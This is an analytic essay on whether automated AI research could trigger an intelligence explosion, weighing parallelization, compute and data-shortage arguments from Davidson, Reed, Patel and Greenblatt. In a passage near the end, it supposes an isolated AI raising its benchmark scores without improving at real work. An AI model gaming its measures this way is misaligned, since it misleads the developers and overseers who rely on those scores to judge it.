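Davidson and Ho disagree less than their arguments suggest. Even the more optimistic of the two thinks a 100,000-fold gain, equal to about five years of recent progress, would more likely than not take longer than a year. Both treat a smaller acceleration as a real possibility.

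Current AI systems do not yet seem to sustain acceleration by themselves, although estimates of how close they are vary. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the effect is growing. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are an unreliable guide to how many useful discoveries a company makes.

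### Work that cannot happen all at once

Even with plenty of chips, some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A leading training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models leave out this constraint, because they allow progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

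Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion could take longer, or research could settle at a faster but steady pace. Copies of one model may be easy to coordinate because they can share code and experiment records directly, but they are likely to have the same blind spots and pursue the same ideas.

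AI agents that try to improve algorithms provide some evidence that adding research labour has diminishing returns. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that what an agent could find in March 2026 was worth about a week of skilled human work. Running the agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth, because the second run had fewer easy improvements left to find. If that pattern holds for stronger systems, having 900 times as many AI researchers would provide much less than 900 times as much useful labour.

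### Experiments and data that could settle the question

Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem does not show this, because there was no comparison with a smaller team given the same time.

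Testing the compute limit requires varying compute while keeping the researchers the same. Ho suggests observing how much software progress researchers make when they are short of compute, and repeating the comparisons of old and new methods in much larger models. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace compute.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each had six days and the same compute budget to turn the same pre-trained model into a useful assistant. How much of the budget they used did not predict how well they did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after only 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours. This suggests that compute was not the main limit on that task. However, the agents chose how much compute to use, and most followed similar recipes, so better researchers might have found more productive uses for the unused compute.

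*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an experimental design that separates the effect of better research methods from the effect of extra compute. An AI research agent repeatedly produces new versions of itself. The experimenters evaluate every version with the same budget, on tasks that were not used to choose the improvements, and compare the results with those of an agent that people developed. This design can measure how much more an improved agent achieves with a fixed amount of compute, but only on tasks small enough to repeat many times.

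Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how this changes over time. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers. Companies could also compare the results of their small experiments with those of the same methods in full-size models. That would show how far they can shrink an experiment before it becomes misleading, and whether better researchers can shrink it further.

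## The dispute over data shortages once AI does the research

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually extrapolate from past efficiency gains. If much of the past gain came from better data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found for small models, these forecasts depend on data continuing to improve after people can no longer supply it. Tom Davidson, who produced some of the forecasts, concludes in Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Others, including former GovAI researcher Tom Reed and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have argued that AI systems would lack data for most of the skills that matter.

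### What Davidson expects in each phase

Davidson considers three phases: AI matches people at AI research, an intelligence explosion follows inside data centres, and AI then learns the rest of the economy's work.

| Phase | Main data shortage | Effect Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Few examples of research judgement, and possibly of most other research tasks | Possibly a significant delay |
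| Software intelligence explosion | No human data above the level of the best experts, or about newly invented methods | Slower progress that still accelerates |
| Spread to other work | No record of how people do most jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

He concedes that in the first phase, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of the job if skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly between tasks. His optimism applies only after AI reaches the level of human researchers, so an earlier data shortage could delay the explosion by years without contradicting him.

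In Davidson's account, the explosion starts when a company's AI systems working alone would make a year's worth of ordinary progress as quickly as its human researchers working alone. He guesses that people and AI together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone, and that software would improve about three times as fast.

He expects few data shortages once AI does the research, because the work the AI has to learn happens at the company itself. If a model does badly at some research task, the company can study the failures, have other models spend a long time writing good demonstrations, and build tests and RL environments for that task. Human experts can still help in the early stages.

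He also does not think the explosion needs ever more data. Greater efficiency means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not train on vastly larger datasets anyway. This addresses the quantity of data, but part of the efficiency gain came from better data, so quality could still be a problem.

### The human-quality ceiling

The human-quality ceiling is roughly the best data a company could readily get from experts or from things experts have built. A leading researcher's step-by-step record of designing an experiment would be near the ceiling, as would an RL environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex program that people wrote.

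Until AI matches the best human work, developers can improve its training data by discarding poor text and hiring better experts. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI passes that level, there is no better human work to copy. An AI system would have to use compute to think for longer, produce a better demonstration than it normally could, and train on the result, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on the moves its search had found. RL environments would also have to reward software that is better than any that exists.

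Data quality can rise above the ceiling because an expert can set a problem she cannot solve, as long as she can recognise a solution. A model's successful attempts are then better than anything she could have written. Davidson therefore expects that data quality will keep improving, but that improving it will take more resources above the ceiling.

He also suggests judging the size of the effect by looking at the many fields where training data is already close to the ceiling. If progress there has not slowed, the ceiling probably matters little. Mathematics is encouraging, since AI has gone from school competitions to open problems. But research judgement has no equivalent of the proof checker that can grade mathematics.

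Forethought's essay describes a case in which the ceiling would make the explosion faster than forecast. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that growing difficulty would already have slowed past progress, and progress above the ceiling would be free of it. Davidson thinks a sudden rise in difficulty is more likely, because making data from scratch is a different kind of work from collecting what people know. The favourable case also assumes that difficulty stops rising at the ceiling, which sceptics would dispute.

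### The paradigm tax

Today's models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be no such material to train on. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". New programming languages and new ways of organising research would have the same effect, and would also make older RL environments less useful.

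The argument depends on AI having uneven abilities. When AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably be faster, more numerous and better read, but still need far more data than they do to learn something new. It could then be as good as people at using the methods it learned from them, but worse than people at using its own inventions.

The company would have to generate a large and varied collection of explanations and worked examples for each invention, because a few papers would not be enough. The amount of text need not be a problem. The experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewrites of a small set of articles used about 650 generated tokens per original token. At that ratio, a million tokens of papers and experimental records would become 650 million, about 1/200 of what OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem. Learning a research method is surely harder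 than answering questions about articles, but even a hundred times as much text would be affordable. Finding out when the new method fails would probably cost more, because it requires experiments.

A company could avoid the tax by keeping its old methods, but it would give up promising new ones. Davidson expects the tax to matter until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. After that, AI might adapt to new methods faster than a field of human researchers, because thousands of copies could practise at once.

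One serious objection, from a reader of Davidson's essay, is that research judgement has to keep up with a moving field. If a system needs a great deal of data to learn which experiments are promising, its judgement will repeatedly fall out of date. On this view, no real explosion can happen until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Davidson's essay partially answers this by suggesting that people would at first handle the parts of research with little data, and that AI systems without human help could compensate by checking and testing constantly. But people can fill this role only while they still understand the research, and constant testing uses compute that experiments also need.

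### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's central premise is that the loss of human data makes every stage harder by about the same proportion. In his example, an intelligence explosion takes four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people. If each stage took 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months, so progress would be slower but would still speed up.

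A longer series shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes two thirds as long as the one before. The total is

12 + 8 + 5.3 + … = 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

With a handicap, step n takes

12 × (2/3)^(n−1) × h_n

months, where h_n is the factor by which the data shortage lengthens that step. If h_n is always 1.5, the total is 54 months. If h_n itself grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375, it exactly cancels the acceleration and every step takes 18 months.

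| Handicap | First three steps (months) | First five steps, total | All steps, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3 | 31 | 36 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 12, 8 | 47 | 54 |
| First step takes 50% longer, and the percentage halves at each step | 18, 10, 6 | 40 | 45 |
| h_n starts at 1.5 and grows by a quarter at each step | 18, 15, 12.5 | 65 | 108 |
| h_n starts at 1.5 and grows by half at each step | 18, 18, 18 | 90 | No limit |
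| Every step takes six extra months | 18, 14, 11.3 | 61 | No limit |

The last row covers data that takes a fixed time to collect, however fast the AI thinks. Davidson's premise leaves this out because he treats the handicap as a percentage. If every step has to wait six months for recordings of human work or the results of long experiments, progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than six months.

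The two-thirds ratio is also generous. If each step is a doubling of efficiency, the ratio corresponds to returns to research effort, r, of about 1.6. Forethought's forecasting paper ended with an adjusted r of 1.2, at which each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. A handicap that grew by only 15% per doubling would then stop the acceleration.

Davidson argues that the lack of human data cannot hurt later steps above the ceiling more than earlier ones, because none of them can draw on it. This is true of the loss of human data, but it does not show that replacing it with AI-generated data increases the resources needed by the same proportion at each step.

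The existing evidence could support either side. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players through self-play, with no obvious obstacle at human level, but it had used no human games, so its results cannot show how much losing them would have hurt. OpenSIR, which checked its answers by majority vote, did much worse when its problems became harder, because many of the hard problems were flawed. If checking gets less reliable as tasks get more advanced, a shortage of data becomes a greater handicap.

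The handicap could also grow as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes a 50-step task, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. The handicap can therefore stay the same if reliability improves as fast as tasks lengthen, but no general law guarantees this.

An equal handicap is most plausible for tasks that a computer can score, such as making training code run faster, and much less certain for choosing research directions. Laboratories could test this in mathematics, where models already outperform most experts, by measuring how much compute each new generation of models needs to produce data that improves the next by a given amount.

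Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a model's output, and it depends on the premise. Doubling the time for every step in the example gives a total of 72 months, but if the handicap grows fast enough, no fixed multiple describes the delay.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

In his essay "The Goodhart Singularity", Reed observes that AI models are good at what they have had a chance to practise, and he doubts that automating AI research would end this dependence on practice. Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, says one engineer spends about a week on each environment, trying to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed asks whether developers expect to keep fixing failures this way throughout an intelligence explosion.

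Reed thinks the usual answer to data shortages, that future systems will need less data, doesn't help where the relevant data does not exist. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He argues that developers lack comparable data for most other tasks, because people have seldom recorded the steps.

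Reed told Transformer that the same shortage would slow the automation of AI research itself. Researchers coordinate dozens of projects, run enormous computing clusters and judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and much of what they know is not written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to train on months of recordings would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays could add several years.

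The chipmaking example is less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which does not depend on making more chips. The other skills are relevant, but AI companies can observe their own researchers and ask them questions, so Reed's argument is weaker for AI research than for fields where the companies have no staff or access.

Patel's version concerns expert demonstrations, which he thinks developers need in every field to get RL started. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites advertisements from data companies for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or draft securities filings. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had already argued that this practice is hard to reconcile with short AI timelines, because companies close to building a system that learned as people do would have little reason to teach models so many skills in advance.

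In August 2026 Patel put the argument to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt thinks AI research would have been little different without the last two doublings in expert-made data. In his view, RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned what to build and now use AI to build much of it. He also estimates that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

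Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. The analogy shows that an input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but it does not show that AI systems cannot replace the experts. Greenblatt described a test that would help settle the matter, in which one model would build two training programmes, the first with current methods and hardly any expert data, and the second with 2024 methods and a great deal of it. He expects the first to do quite well.

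*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) rejects the idea that AI learns a skill only from examples of that skill. Nobody had recordings of an AI doing what current systems do, so models must have built some of their abilities from simpler examples. How far models can do this is uncertain. In the RL experiments, training on mathematics often didn't improve performance in programming or science, which is closer to what Patel would expect.

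Patel nevertheless said after the debate that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that a large speed-up was plausible. Greenblatt's median estimate is four or five years of AI progress in one year once AI matches the top human experts at AI research.

### Too few examples of long tasks

Long tasks make the shortage worse because each attempt takes a long time to produce a result. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in a day, but one attempt to run a real company for a year takes a year. Research projects are also slow. If a company had 1,000 researchers who each completed two projects a year, it could record only 2,000 examples annually, while Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems for RL.

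A finished research paper is a poor substitute for such a record, since it usually leaves out the abandoned experiments and the reasons for abandoning them. Patel adds that a developer may not even be able to test for some long-term skills. Nobody can put a real trade negotiation into a simulated environment, so an AI training its successor might not discover that the successor negotiated badly until someone used it.

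Greenblatt's answer is to break research into shorter tasks. A model could practise improving very small language models on eight chips, fine-tuning larger ones, or finding bugs that developers had deliberately put into training code. Progress on such tasks is often easier to measure than progress on a proof, because developers can see, for example, that a method has achieved half the desired speed-up. Companies could also turn their models' real experiments into practice tasks once they knew the results.

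This would produce much more data, but AI may not learn the most important judgements from it. Greenblatt himself expects AI to struggle most with decisions about very large experiments, where a laboratory gets only a few tries and results from small models can be misleading.

Patel suspects that short tasks would also fail to teach a model to find ideas such as scaling laws, which required researchers to think of a new kind of investigation. Greenblatt thinks AI research depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and more on good intuition about many practical details. If he is right, practice on short tasks should cover more of the work, but the model would still need some way to acquire that intuition.

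He sees some evidence that AI is getting better at learning on the job. He estimates that a leading model can learn as much about a large software project in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, while models from a couple of years earlier could learn about as much as a person learns in a day. But current models then stop improving, when they still know much less than someone who has worked on the project for two years. Long research projects depend on that deeper knowledge.

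### Whether learning methods transfer

Forethought's main answer to the shortage of real-world data is that learning methods transfer between fields even when trained models do not. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network for either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone did mathematics, yet people can learn mathematics.

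Davidson therefore expects AI researchers to invent a highly sample-efficient way of learning while working only on digital tasks. They might develop it on programming and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software. They would revise it until it worked on tasks very different from the original ones, and would check it on a few physical tasks. The method might be a better way to train from scratch or learn from a prompt, or a way to generate a lot of useful practice from a little real data.

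His two examples from AI show that a method can be useful in many fields, but the forecast requires one that is also sample-efficient in many fields. Neither AlphaZero nor the Transformer learns from as little data as a person does. AlphaZero had to play a huge number of new matches to learn each game, and could do so because it had the rules. Human learning is a better example because it is both general and sample-efficient, but it shows only that such a method can exist.

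Self-driving cars are a counterexample. According to Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that driving programs followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limited how quickly developers could learn from each version. A more sample-efficient method would need fewer trials on real roads, but each trial would take just as long.

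Reed instead asks how researchers in a data centre would know which learning method was better. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a programming test on which the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI could keep raising its scores on tests like this without improving at real work, which is the "Goodhart Singularity" of his title.

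Reed suspects that simulation is also limited in business and politics. Customers reveal their preferences only when they make a choice, so the data on what they will buy does not exist until someone offers them the product. He compares a superintelligence that has never left its data centre to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where his careful plans fail as soon as the other players act.

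This argument is strong against a completely isolated laboratory. Davidson assumes a laboratory that can test its methods on some real tasks, and a few such tests might be enough to reject a method that worked only in simulation. The disagreement is then about how many real tests a laboratory would need and how long each would take, which neither side has measured.

There is some direct evidence on AI-designed learning methods. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five parts of standard RL programs, then tested the new versions on simulated robots, cars and simple control problems. The best new version beat the original in all 26 combinations of task and program. Separate searches often found the same improvements. In 21 of 22 cases involving two of the three programs, the winning version used an error formula that was less sensitive to large mistakes.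 Some of the new programs also worked on tasks not used in the search.

These results support the idea that useful learning rules can carry over to new tasks, but only from one simulation to another. The gains also shrank when the starting program was better. When Li and colleagues repeated the search for nine tasks from stronger, publicly available code, the median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% from their own basic versions.

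The work also shows that learning methods can be hard to judge. One program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Fully testing all 230 candidates in one search would have taken an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours. Screening them with shorter runs reduced this to about 87. A search for a general method that learns as efficiently as people do would presumably need much larger tests, so even if it solved the data shortage, it could use a lot of research compute.

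### Learning the rest of the economy's work

A system that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to see each job being done. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. This would work for common occupations, but where only one person does a job, AI would have to follow that person as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

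Greenblatt argues that AI could transform the world without learning every job. Systems that were extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could change the economy even if they were poor at politics. Patel compares this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how Parliament worked. However, building factories and robots requires physical trials, so even if Greenblatt is right that AI could learn fewer skills, it would still need real-world data.

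Much of the data on existing jobs belongs to companies that may refuse to share it because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects AI developers to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. He acknowledges that some companies might hold out for a better price, and that employees might resist helping to replace themselves. But he thinks that once one company in a competitive industry had adopted AI, the others would have to follow. Reed agrees that the data is valuable and concludes that its owners have more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests that if they will not sell, AI companies may enter those industries themselves and collect the data by doing the work.
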